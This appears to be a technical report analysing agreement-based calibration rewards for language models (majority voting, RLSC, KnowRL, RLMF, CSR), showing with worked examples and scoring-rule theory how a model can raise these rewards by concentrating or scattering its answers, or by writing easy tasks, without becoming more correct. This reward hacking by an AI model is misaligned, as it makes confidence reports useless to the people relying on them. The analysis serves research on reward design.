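# Degenerate confidence incentives in agreement-based calibration rewards for language models

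## Confidence, agreement and training by reward

A language model asked "How many seasons of The Smurfs are there?" eight times may give different answers. Suppose that six answers mean nine, one means eight and one means ten. The spread looks like an estimate of the model's reliability, even though nobody asked for one. Eight answers of "nine" would suggest that the model is sure, while eight different numbers would suggest that it is guessing. Researchers have used this idea to build confidence scores and, more recently, training methods that reward a model when the agreement among its answers matches their correctness or the confidence it states. The weakness of these agreement-based calibration rewards is that a model can change how much its answers agree without learning anything about The Smurfs. Understanding when this matters requires some statistics and a little reinforcement learning.

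### From repeated answers to a confidence score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and so to every possible answer. The policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a question. One answer sampled from the policy is a rollout, and the K rollouts for the same question form a group. Rollouts vary because the software picks each token at random according to its probability, usually after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened the distribution. Lower temperatures generally produce more agreement, so agreement depends partly on the sampling settings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, did not find their confidence measure particularly sensitive to such settings.

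Counting agreement requires a rule for when two answers are the same. "9" and "There are nine seasons of The Smurfs" are different strings with the same meaning. An equivalence judge is a program that takes the question and two answers and returns yes or no. Farquhar and colleagues check whether each answer entails the other in the context of the question, and count the pair as equivalent only if both entailments hold. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), who introduced the training method CSR (Calibration with Semantic Reward) in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, instead prompt GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, to determine whether two responses convey the same meaning. They use the same prompt, with the reference answer in place of the second response, to decide whether a rollout is correct.

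Judges make mistakes, and some pairs of answers have no clear verdict. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes only 1998. The judge that Farquhar and colleagues used put these answers in separate groups, so their method rated the model as uncertain. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares automatic groupings of answers with a human's. A language-model judge, an entailment classifier and a method based on text embeddings scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on measures where 1 is a perfect match.

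A rollout's agreement rate is the share of the other K − 1 rollouts that the judge marks as having the same meaning. In the Smurfs example, each "nine" agrees with five of the seven others, a rate of 0.71, while the "eight" and the "ten" each have a rate of 0. The expected value of this rate is the agreement probability. If the judge is consistent, the agreement probability equals the probability that the policy produces an answer with that meaning. An answer that comes up 60 per cent of the time has an agreement probability of 0.6, regardless of the number of rollouts.

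An agreement rate belongs to one rollout. Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, describes the whole group. The version that Yu and colleagues use goes through the rollouts in order. Each one joins the first cluster whose first member the judge finds equivalent to it, or else starts a new cluster. The share of rollouts in cluster m then serves as an estimate P(m) of that meaning's probability, and the semantic entropy is

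SE = −Σ P(m) ln P(m),

with the sum running over the clusters. It is 0 when all rollouts share one meaning and ln K when no two do. Yu and colleagues convert it into a derived confidence, exp(−SE), which runs the other way. If k meanings are equally common, the derived confidence is 1/k.

For the eight Smurfs answers, the shares are 6/8, 1/8 and 1/8, which gives an entropy of about 0.74 and a derived confidence of 0.48. This is well below the leading answer's share of 0.75 because stray answers lower the result sharply in this formula. When Yu and colleagues put the same question sixteen times to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, fifteen rollouts answered nine seasons. The other invented a second series, which alone lowered the derived confidence from 1 to 0.792. With eight rollouts, the lowest possible derived confidence is 1/8, which occurs when all the answers differ,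 so even a question that the model always gets wrong can never get a derived confidence of 0.

Stated confidence, by contrast, is a number or phrase in which the model reports how sure it is. It needs only one rollout, but it can vary between rollouts. Yu and colleagues show three rollouts from one model that all name the right song, "Take It Easy", but report different confidences in it.

### Calibration and discrimination

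A confidence score, however it is produced, is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, the model should be right on 80 per cent of the questions where its confidence is 0.8. A score discriminates well if it tends to be higher on questions the model gets right than on those it gets wrong, even if the values don't match the model's accuracy.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) computes it by sorting predictions into confidence bins of equal width, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. Suppose a model answers five questions with confidence 0.9 and gets three right, and answers another five with confidence 0.3 and gets one right. The gaps are 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the ECE is their average,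 0.2. With so few questions, this figure is very rough. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) prefers the name "estimated calibration error" because any reported value is computed from a finite sample.

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Of the answers to the ten questions, four are right and six are wrong, so there are 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, and the two tie in 10. AUROC is therefore (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

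A model can do well on either measure and badly on the other. If the model gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.4, its ECE would be 0, since it gets four in ten right, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and the confidence scores would be useless for deciding which answers to trust. If it instead replaced 0.9 and 0.3 with 0.99 and 0.98, its AUROC would stay at 0.71 and its ECE would rise to almost 0.6.

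Derived confidence is assigned to a whole question, while correctness is judged for each rollout, so comparing them requires a convention. When computing ECE, Yu and colleagues use the share of correct rollouts as a question's accuracy. AUROC requires a binary label, so they count a question as correct when at least half of its rollouts are correct.

### Scores that make honesty pay

ECE and AUROC are computed over a batch of questions, but most training methods need a score for each answer. Proper scoring rules, which come from the theory of forecasting, provide one. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief as a probability; under a strictly proper rule, every other report has a worse expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn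 Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and to John McCarthy, who stated the general condition in 1956. They write scores as penalties, but this report reverses the signs because training maximises reward.

Let y be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be the reported confidence. The Brier score is then −(c − y)². The logarithmic score is ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Suppose the answer is right with probability p. The expected Brier score is

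−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −(c − p)² − p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right contains c, and it reaches its maximum of zero when c = p. For the logarithmic score, the derivative of p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c) is also zero at c = p. The table shows the case p = 0.7 and includes, for contrast, a linear score, −|c − y|, which looks just as reasonable but is not proper.

| Reported confidence | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected linear score |
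|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 | −0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | −0.21 | −0.61 | −0.42 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.76 | −0.34 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −∞ | −0.30 |

Under the linear score, a forecaster who is 70 per cent sure does best to claim certainty. The logarithmic score gives an unbounded penalty if that claim is wrong. The zero–one score falls between the two, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes it as proper but not strictly proper. This score depends only on which side of one half the forecast falls, so the forecaster gets the same score for reporting 70 per cent as for claiming certainty.

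The derivation holds p fixed while c varies. A weather forecaster cannot affect whether it rains, so they can ignore the leftover term p(1 − p).

### Training on correctness alone

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy so that it earns more reward. For questions with a known answer, the usual reward is 1 for a rollout judged correct and 0 for any other. Training with this reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

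Many of these methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it by comparing each rollout with its own group. If rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

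The update makes every token of a rollout more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. A cap limits how much any one update can gain from changing a probability. In the Smurfs example, six of the eight answers are right, so the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of +0.58, and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73.

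GRPO as first published also subtracts a penalty, equal to a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy and a frozen reference model, usually the model before training. The divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy differs more from the reference. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04 and Yu and colleagues used β = 0.01. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), many implementations drop the penalty by setting β to 0.

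Since the advantage measures differences within a group, a group with equal rewards provides no learning signal. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that this holds however many of the rollouts were wrong. A group of eight wrong answers produces no gradient from the correctness reward, whether the answers name eight different people or all name the same one.

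More generally, a policy's expected correctness reward on a question is the total probability it gives to right answers, regardless of how it distributes the rest among wrong ones. Suppose two policies are each right a quarter of the time. One spreads the remaining three quarters evenly over twelve wrong names, and its derived confidence, computed from the true probabilities, is 0.09. The other puts all of it on a single wrong name, and its derived confidence is 0.57. Both receive the same expected reward. Stated confidence has a related problem. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes how a lucky guess earns the same reward as a well-founded answer and a wrong answer is penalized no more than an admission of ignorance, so guessing with full confidence never lowers the reward.

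Because a correctness reward ignores confidence, calibration can improve or worsen during training, and it has done both. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Correctness training raised its accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7 to 63.0 per cent and lowered the ECE of its stated confidence from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. Its average confidence on a competition test rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence grew.

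Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that, without a term that rewards variety, every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single response. This is too strong, because any mixture of right answers earns the full reward of 1. A policy that spreads its probability over several correct phrasings is as optimal as one that puts it all on one. Something other than the reward's maximum, perhaps the path that training takes, must explain the rise in confidence.

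A sample in Yu and colleagues' appendix shows how far such a drift can go. The question is who said that one man's vulgarity is another's lyric, and the reference answer is Justice Harlan. Before training, their Llama model named the comedian George Carlin in ten of sixteen rollouts and gave three other wrong names in the remaining six, for a derived confidence of 0.353. After correctness training on HotpotQA, it named Carlin in all sixteen, and the derived confidence rose to 1.000.

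An obvious repair is to add a calibration reward that penalizes agreement on a wrong answer. But unlike the weather forecaster, the policy produces the sample from which its confidence is computed, and each update that changes its answers also changes how much they agree. A policy that gives the same answer every time has a derived confidence of 1 on every question, whether or not it has learned who said the line.

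## Three kinds of reward built on agreement

Agreement can enter a reward in three ways: as the thing rewarded, as a target for stated confidence, or as a confidence score that has to match correctness. To compare the designs, this section uses one question with a group of eight rollouts. Two are correct, three share a wrong answer, X, and the other three each give a different wrong answer. Each correct rollout agrees with one of the seven others, so its agreement rate is 1/7. The rate is 2/7 for each rollout that answers X and 0 for each of the remaining three.

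### Agreement as the reward

A correctness reward requires someone to know the answers, and for new questions often nobody does. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models directly on test questions without the answers. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, samples a group, extracts the final answer from each rollout and treats the most common one as if it were correct. If ŷ is the majority answer and yᵢ is the answer of rollout i, the reward is

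rᵢ = 1 if yᵢ = ŷ, and 0 otherwise.

The reward scores each answer by whether it matches the majority answer, so it doesn't require knowing the correct one. In the example, X wins with three votes to the correct answer's two. Each X rollout earns 1 and every other rollout earns 0. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +1.29 for X and −0.77 for the rest, so the update makes X more likely and the correct answer less likely. On the same group, a correctness reward would produce advantages of +1.73 for the correct rollouts and −0.58 for the others.

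Zuo and colleagues used larger groups, with 64 rollouts for the vote and 32 of those for the update. The reward has hardly changed since. *SelectTTRL* (2026), which selects the questions worth training on, still uses it as the standard procedure.

A larger vote is not necessarily more accurate. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two sources of error: the policy's most probable answer may be wrong, or the sample may happen to favour some other answer. Suppose the policy gives the correct answer with probability 1/4, the wrong answer X with probability 3/8, and otherwise an answer that no other rollout gives. In a group of eight rollouts, X would win about 59 per cent of the time and the correct answer about 25 per cent, with ties making up the remainder. With 64 rollouts, the correct answer would win only about 9 per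 cent of the time, because it wins only when the sample happens to favour it, and extra rollouts make that less likely.

The majority-vote reward also doesn't depend on the margin. X would still earn 1 if it had won by eight votes to none. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes the vote for reducing a whole distribution of answers to a binary label and discarding every answer outside the majority. In the extreme case where all eight answers differ, the first would earn 1 and the other seven 0, because the pseudo-code that Zuo and colleagues give counts answers with a standard Python function that breaks ties by order of appearance.

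Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, replaced the vote with a smooth quantity. They asked what majority voting implicitly optimises, and settled on the probability that two independent samples from the policy are identical. If π(y) is the probability of response y, this is

F(π) = Σ π(y)²,

with the sum running over all possible responses. They call the method reinforcement learning via self-confidence (RLSC). Since F is also the average of π(y) over the policy's own responses, RLSC in effect scores each response by its own probability. There is no separate target and no need for correct answers.

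Suppose the shares in the example group are the policy's true probabilities. Then F = (2/8)² + (3/8)² + 3 × (1/8)² = 0.25. An X scores 0.375, a correct answer 0.25 and a stray answer 0.125. This is the same order as in the vote, but here the correct answer gets some credit. F cannot exceed the largest single probability, so it reaches its maximum of 1 only when one response has all the probability. That response can be right or wrong, although Li and colleagues describe it as the most probable one.

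This formula does not fully match the training that Li and colleagues carried out, and it fits short answers better than long ones. Their π(y) is the probability of an entire response, including the reasoning, so two solutions that reach the same number in different words count as different. This probability is also tiny for long responses. If each token of a 500-token response has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻²³. In a variant that Li and colleagues found effective, the training loss weights each sampled response by π(y) + α, with α around 0.1. On a long response, almost all of that weight is α, which is the same for every sample, so it is unclear how closely the practical method follows F on long chains of reasoning.

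RLSC is one of many methods that draw their reward from a model's confidence or entropy. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists a series of them in addition to majority voting.

Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, reward agreement about something other than an answer, namely whether the model can do a task at all. The model first writes tasks that it classes as feasible or infeasible, guided by a few examples. It then judges each task k = 8 times, and the reward for task x is the share of verdicts vᵢ that match the majority:

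r(x) = (1/k) Σ 1[vᵢ = majority verdict],

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Eight identical verdicts earn 1 and a five-to-three split earns 0.625. As there are only two possible verdicts, the reward can't fall below one half. Nobody checks whether the model can really do the task. Applied to the eight answers in the example, the same formula would give the whole group 3/8, the share of X.

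Because the model writes the tasks, it can also raise agreement by writing ones with obvious verdicts. In spot checks during training, Kale and Dhami found that the tasks became too simple or too complex, with wording that made consensus likely. They responded with filters that discard near-duplicates, garbled text and tasks containing words such as "image" or "video", which a text-only model can easily tell it cannot do. The filters remove some easy ways to reach consensus, but the model still earns the full reward for a unanimous wrong verdict on any task that passes them.

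### Agreement as the target for stated confidence

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) presents RLMF, a method that trains models to express uncertainty when their answers are inconsistent. The goal, called faithful calibration, is for stated confidence to match how consistently the model answers, whether or not the answers are right.

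In RLMF, the model attaches a confidence cᵢ, between 0 and 1, to each sentence i of its response. A judge, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, then checks the sentence against other sampled responses. A consistent response counts as 1, an inconsistent one as 0 and one that doesn't bear on the sentence as one half. The average, gᵢ, is the sentence's measured consistency, and for short answers it is essentially the agreement rate. For a response with N sentences, the faithfulness reward is

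r_faith = (1/N) Σ [1 − (cᵢ − gᵢ)²].

This reward scores stated confidence using the Brier score plus one, with agreement in place of correctness, so it needs no known correct answers. Liu and colleagues also tried the absolute difference and two versions of cross-entropy, but the squared difference worked best in their early experiments.

Suppose each rollout in the example is a single sentence with a stated confidence of 0.8. The faithfulness reward is 0.57 for a correct rollout, 0.74 for one that answers X and 0.36 for one with a stray answer. X earns the most because its agreement rate is closest to 0.8. To earn the full reward of 1, the model would have to state a confidence of 0.14 for the correct answer, 0.29 for X and 0 for the stray answers.

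Liu and colleagues combine this faithfulness reward with four others. The accuracy reward, a, is the usual correctness reward. The factual-calibration reward is 1 − (c̄ − a)², where c̄ is the average stated confidence in the response. The other two enforce the output format. The weights are 12 for faithfulness, 1 each for accuracy and factual calibration, and 3 for each format reward. Computing the full RLMF reward therefore requires known correct answers, although computing the faithfulness term does not.

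The two calibration terms pull stated confidence towards different targets. For a one-sentence response they add up to

13 − 12(c − g)² − (c − a)².

This is highest at c = (12g + a)/13, where it equals 13 − (12/13)(g − a)². In the example, the best stated confidence is 0.21 for the correct answer and 0.26 for X. Even a model that could tell which of its answers was right would score highest by expressing more confidence in the wrong one.

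The remaining penalty, (12/13)(g − a)², doesn't contain c, so no stated confidence can reduce it, but a change in agreement or correctness can. A stray wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns the full 13 from the calibration terms, while the correct answer can earn at most 12.32. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and Motani, 2026) calls this kind of problem confidence reward hacking, in which a model under a poorly designed reward can gain by answering wrongly so that its confidence is calibrated. Here the accuracy reward raises the correct answer's maximum total to 13.32, above the wrong answer's 13.

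RLMF also has a threshold of 0.10, which belongs to a separate step that adjusts the advantages. For each response, Liu and colleagues compute the share of sentences whose stated confidence is within 0.10 of measured consistency. They also ask the model how confident it is that its stated and internal confidence match, and treat the reply as a prediction of that share. If P is the prediction and S is the actual share, then

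Z = 1 − (P − S)².

When a response has an above-average faithfulness reward within its group, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z, a factor between 1 and 2. This strengthens the update for a response whose confidence was already relatively faithful, but it never turns a below-average faithfulness reward into an above-average one.

Yu and colleagues say that RLMF treats agreement as a target to be reported, whereas their own CSR reshapes the answers from which agreement is computed. This describes RLMF's faithfulness formula accurately, but its training less well. Liu and colleagues draw 32 rollouts per question and use them both to estimate agreement and to update the policy. GRPO reinforces whole rollouts, so the update changes the probabilities of the answers as well as those of the confidence scores, and the agreement target can move during training.

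Other methods fix the agreement target before training. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, sample twenty answers per question from a model and record how many agree with its default answer. They then freeze the model, train only small add-on modules and an output that predicts the recorded agreement, and later correct this output with a small set of questions with known answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) likewise uses agreement among ten samples as a target for ordinary supervised training. Its first attempt failed because a filter had removed the low-confidence examples, leaving too little variation in the targets to learn from.

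A reward can also keep the squared error and drop agreement. *CALIBER* (2026) compares stated confidence with the correctness of the rollout, the accuracy of its whole group, or a mixture of the two. In the example, the group target would be 0.25 for all eight rollouts, regardless of how the six wrong answers were distributed. Both targets require a known correct answer for every training question.

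### Agreement scored against correctness

CSR has no stated confidence. It treats agreement as the model's confidence and rewards it for matching correctness. Let Qⱼ be 1 if rollout j is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let sⱼᵢ be 1 if rollouts j and i have the same meaning and 0 if they don't. The calibration reward that Yu and colleagues define is

rⱼ = −(1/(K − 1)) Σ CE(sⱼᵢ, Qⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other K − 1 rollouts and CE is the cross-entropy, the negative of the logarithmic score. A correct rollout should agree with the others, and a wrong one should disagree with them.

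Since sⱼᵢ and Qⱼ are each 0 or 1, the cross-entropy would be zero for a match and infinite for a mismatch. Yu and colleagues avoid infinite values by clipping 0 and 1 to ε and 1 − ε, where ε is one millionth. A match then contributes almost exactly 0 and a mismatch contributes ln ε, or −13.8. Each correct rollout in the example matches in one pair and mismatches in six, which gives a reward of −11.8. Each X mismatches in two pairs, which gives −3.9. The stray answers agree with no other answer, as wrong answers should, so their reward is practically 0.

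The only thing that varies between rollouts is the share of pairs that match. If p̂ⱼ is the agreement rate of rollout j, this share is

Qⱼp̂ⱼ + (1 − Qⱼ)(1 − p̂ⱼ).

The reward is the agreement rate for a correct rollout and one minus the agreement rate for a wrong one. Yu and colleagues use this normalised form in training. The rewards are 1/7 for each correct rollout, 5/7 for each X and 1 for each stray answer.

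If the calibration reward were the only reward, the clipped and normalised forms would give the same advantages, because GRPO's normalisation removes differences of scale and offset. With a correctness reward added, the advantages differ because the clipped form spreads the same values over a range 13.8 times as wide, so the same calibration weight λ would have 13.8 times the effect.

The normalised form also equals 1 − |p̂ⱼ − Qⱼ|, which is the linear score plus one. The logarithm disappears because CSR applies it to each pair, where only two values are possible, and then averages. Despite the cross-entropy in its definition, CSR therefore uses the linear rule to score agreement, and under that rule a forecaster who is 70 per cent sure gets the best expected score by claiming certainty.

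CSR needs correct answers, but its calibration reward alone ranks the correct rollouts last in this group. Yu and colleagues therefore multiply the calibration reward by λ, which rises from 0.8 to 1.2 in their main experiments, and add a correctness reward of 1 for correct rollouts. At λ = 1, the totals are 1.14 for a correct rollout, 0.71 for an X and 1 for a stray answer. The correct answers then rank first, but the stray answers are still above the group's average of 0.93, so GRPO reinforces them too.

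The equivalence judge affects these values directly. It compares 28 pairs of rollouts for each group of eight. To reduce this work, Yu and colleagues also tested a rule that counts two answers as equivalent if enough of their words overlap. They suspect that this rule treats paraphrases of the same sentence-length answer as different answers. Rewording the same mistake could then lower a wrong rollout's agreement rate and so raise its reward.

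The table shows what each reward gives the three types of rollout in the example.

| Reward | Correct (two rollouts) | X (three rollouts) | Stray wrong answer (three rollouts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority voting | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| RLSC, using the group's shares | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| RLMF faithfulness, stated confidence 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| CSR calibration, normalised | 0.14 | 0.71 | 1 |

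None of the agreement-based rewards scores the correct answer highest. Three of them give the top score to the common wrong answer, while CSR gives it to wrong answers that occur only once.

### What the model can change

A reward reinforces whatever raises it, and in each design the agreement itself is open to change.

| Design | What it scores | Target | Correct answers needed? | What the model can change to raise the reward |
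|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | An answer | The group's most common answer | No | Give the most common answer more often |
| RLSC | A response's probability | None | No | Concentrate probability on fewer responses |
| KnowRL | A task the model wrote | The majority verdict on feasibility | No | Give the same verdict more often, or write tasks with obvious verdicts |
| RLMF | Stated confidence | Agreement | Not for faithfulness, but for the accuracy and factual-calibration rewards | State a different confidence, change how much its answers agree, or answer correctly more often |
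| CSR | Agreement | Correctness | Yes | Repeat correct answers, vary wrong ones, or earn the added correctness reward more often |

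## Why a model that controls its own target prefers extremes

A model can improve a calibration reward by stating a more accurate confidence or by making the target easier to predict. The expected Brier loss (the score with its sign reversed) is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), where p is now the probability of whatever outcome the confidence c predicts. An honest confidence (c = p) removes the first term, but the second, the variance of the outcome, disappears only when p is 0 or 1. A weather forecaster cannot change that variance. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that McCarthy made this an explicit assumption in 1956: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". The principal is whoever pays for the forecast. A language model scored on agreement among its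 own answers breaks this assumption, because those answers determine the outcome it is predicting.

### Why certainty scores best

The problem extends beyond the Brier score. For any fixed report c, the expected score is p times the score if the outcome occurs plus (1 − p) times the score if it doesn't, which is a straight line when plotted against p. A forecaster who knows p picks the report whose line is highest at that point, so the best attainable expected score, G(p), is the upper edge of these lines. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex, which means that it can bend upwards but never downwards. A convex function on an interval reaches its maximum at an end, so no uncertain outcome can have a higher best expected score than both certain ones.

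For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 at p = 0.5, −0.21 at 0.7, −0.09 at 0.9, and 0 at both p = 0 and p = 1. The logarithmic score has the same shape, with values of −0.69, −0.61, −0.33 and 0 at the same points.

One might hope for a rule that elicits honest reports but has the same best score for every p. A theorem by Gneiting and Raftery, on which Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, build their analysis, rules this out. When G is smooth, the expected score under any proper rule is

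S(c, p) = G(c) + G′(c)(p − c),

where G′ is the slope of G. This is the line that touches G at c. If G were flat, its slope would be zero and every report would get the same score. Strict properness requires G to be strictly convex, so any rule that makes honesty the only best report also gives at least one certain outcome a higher score than any uncertain one.

The two extremes need not score equally. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a blog post that preceded the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, gives the example G(p) = p², which is equivalent to the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 whenever the outcome occurs. Honest reporting is still best for any given p, but certainty that the outcome will occur scores 1 and certainty that it won't scores 0. Under the plain Brier score the two extremes tie, so if the outcome is that another rollout agrees, a model can do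 equally well by always agreeing with itself or by never doing so.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Most of the theory concerns performative forecasts, where the forecaster influences the outcome only through the forecast. In the model that Oesterheld and colleagues use, a report c leads to an outcome with probability f(c), and the report is honest if it is a fixed point, c = f(c). Their example is a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the prediction, and the honest forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The expected Brier score is −0.24 for 0.6 and −0.09 for the other two. Among the honest forecasts, the system would therefore score best with 0.1 or 0.9, and the score would give it no incentive to choose 0.1, under which the bank probably survives, over 0.9.

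The best forecast need not be honest at all. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models an outcome that drifts towards the forecast:

f(c) = αc + (1 − α)p₀,

where p₀ is the original probability and α is the strength of the influence. Suppose that p₀ = 0.7 and α = 0.25. An honest report of 0.7 has an expected Brier loss of 0.210. A report of 0.8 raises the true probability to 0.725. The report is now wrong by 0.075, which costs about 0.006, but the variance falls by about 0.011, so the total loss is 0.205. At α = 0.5 the best report is 1, even though the outcome then has a probability of only 0.85.

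A model that controls its own target prefers extremes because a small departure from an honest report reduces accuracy very little, since the error is squared, while the variance changes in proportion to the departure. The blog post compares the forecaster to a trader who already owns securities that pay out if a candidate wins. The trader may buy one more at a slight loss if the purchase makes the win more likely, since that raises the value of the others.

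Oesterheld and colleagues show that the problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule. For any honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1, they construct an influence f under which it is the only honest forecast but some other report scores higher. If f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the optimal report has zero probability of being both honest and short of certainty. These results assume that the forecaster knows f and maximises the expected score. The size of the error depends on the strength of the influence. With two outcomes and the Brier score, the best report differs from the true probability by at most half the maximum slope of f. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 random linear influences, the average distance between the best report and the true distribution was 0.10.

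Chan tried to restore honesty with audits, modelled as an expected penalty that grows with the distance between c and p₀. If the penalty is (κ/2)(c − p₀)², where κ sets its strength, the best report under the drift model and the Brier score is

c = p₀ + α(2p₀ − 1)/(κ + 2 − 4α),

provided that κ + 2 − 4α is positive and the result lies between 0 and 1. With κ = 2, the report in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.73. A heavier penalty would bring it closer to 0.7 but never all the way. Chan proves that the same holds for every strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike, unless p₀ is 0, 0.5 or 1. The audit also requires someone who can tell what p₀ was, and Chan leaves open how to impose such a cost on an algorithm.

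Influence over the outcome favours extreme reports only if the forecaster can use it to make the outcome more certain. In another of Chan's models, a near-certain forecast makes the outcome less certain, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home on election day. The best reports in that model are closer to one half than p₀ is.

Changing the scoring rule can help when there are two outcomes. Given a limit on the slope of f, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the best report as close to honest as desired. But these rules make accuracy much more important for some probabilities than for others. With a slope limit of 1 and a permitted error of 0.01, their formula makes accuracy near 2/3 about 130,000 times as important as accuracy near 1/2. They prove that for any rule with such a guarantee, this imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. And because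 G is still convex, the rule still rewards some honest forecasts more than others. For three outcomes, they prove that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, so a general fix is unlikely for free-form questions, which have many possible answers.

### Answers that change what the confidence predicts

In these models, the forecaster has to misport its beliefs to move the outcome, so it gains influence only by giving up accuracy. A language model that states its confidence doesn't have this trade-off, because it can change how often its answers agree and then report the new agreement probability honestly.

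Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, studied a human version of this problem. A worker must photograph a site tomorrow, by day or by night, and forecasts which she will choose. Working by day is worth 10 to her if it is sunny, 5 if it is cloudy and nothing if it rains. Working at night is worth 0, 5 and 8 respectively. The chances of sun, cloud and rain are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If she plans to toss a coin when it is cloudy, the probability of daytime work is 0.8. If she forecasts 0.8, the client's scoring rule, which pays at most 5, will pay her 4.85 for working by day and 1.21 for working at night. She is therefore better off working by day if it is cloudy than tossing the coin. Planning to do that raises the true probability of daytime work to 0.9, and forecasting 0.9 raises her expected payment further.

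Oka and colleagues prove that under a strictly proper rule the worker's best declaration always matches her best plan. The rule distorts the plan itself, although she never gives up more value from the work than the rule's maximum payment. In the example, doubling that maximum to 10 would make her work by day even in the rain, because she would lose 0.8 on average from the work and gain about 0.94 from being perfectly predictable. Her forecast would be honest but useless for predicting what she would have done without the reward.

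If a language model spreads its answers evenly over k meanings, its agreement probability p is 1/k. If it also states a confidence of 1/k, its expected Brier loss is (1/k)(1 − 1/k), which is 0 for one meaning, 0.25 for two, 0.09 for ten and about 0.01 for a hundred. The model can therefore get a perfect score by always giving answers with the same meaning, or approach one by scattering its answers over many meanings, whether or not the answers are right.

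### One sibling at a time, or the whole group

How much a model gains from extreme agreement depends on a detail of the reward that doesn't affect which confidence is best. The comparison below is worked out here, not taken from a published source. A rollout's siblings are the other K − 1 rollouts in its group. Suppose each sibling agrees with the rollout independently with probability p. Let sᵢ be 1 if sibling i agrees and 0 otherwise, and let the agreement rate ĝ be the average of the sᵢ.

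A pairwise target compares the stated confidence with each sibling separately and averages the losses:

(1/(K − 1)) Σ (c − sᵢ)², with expected value (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

A group-rate target averages the siblings first and squares once:

(c − ĝ)², with expected value (c − p)² + p(1 − p)/(K − 1).

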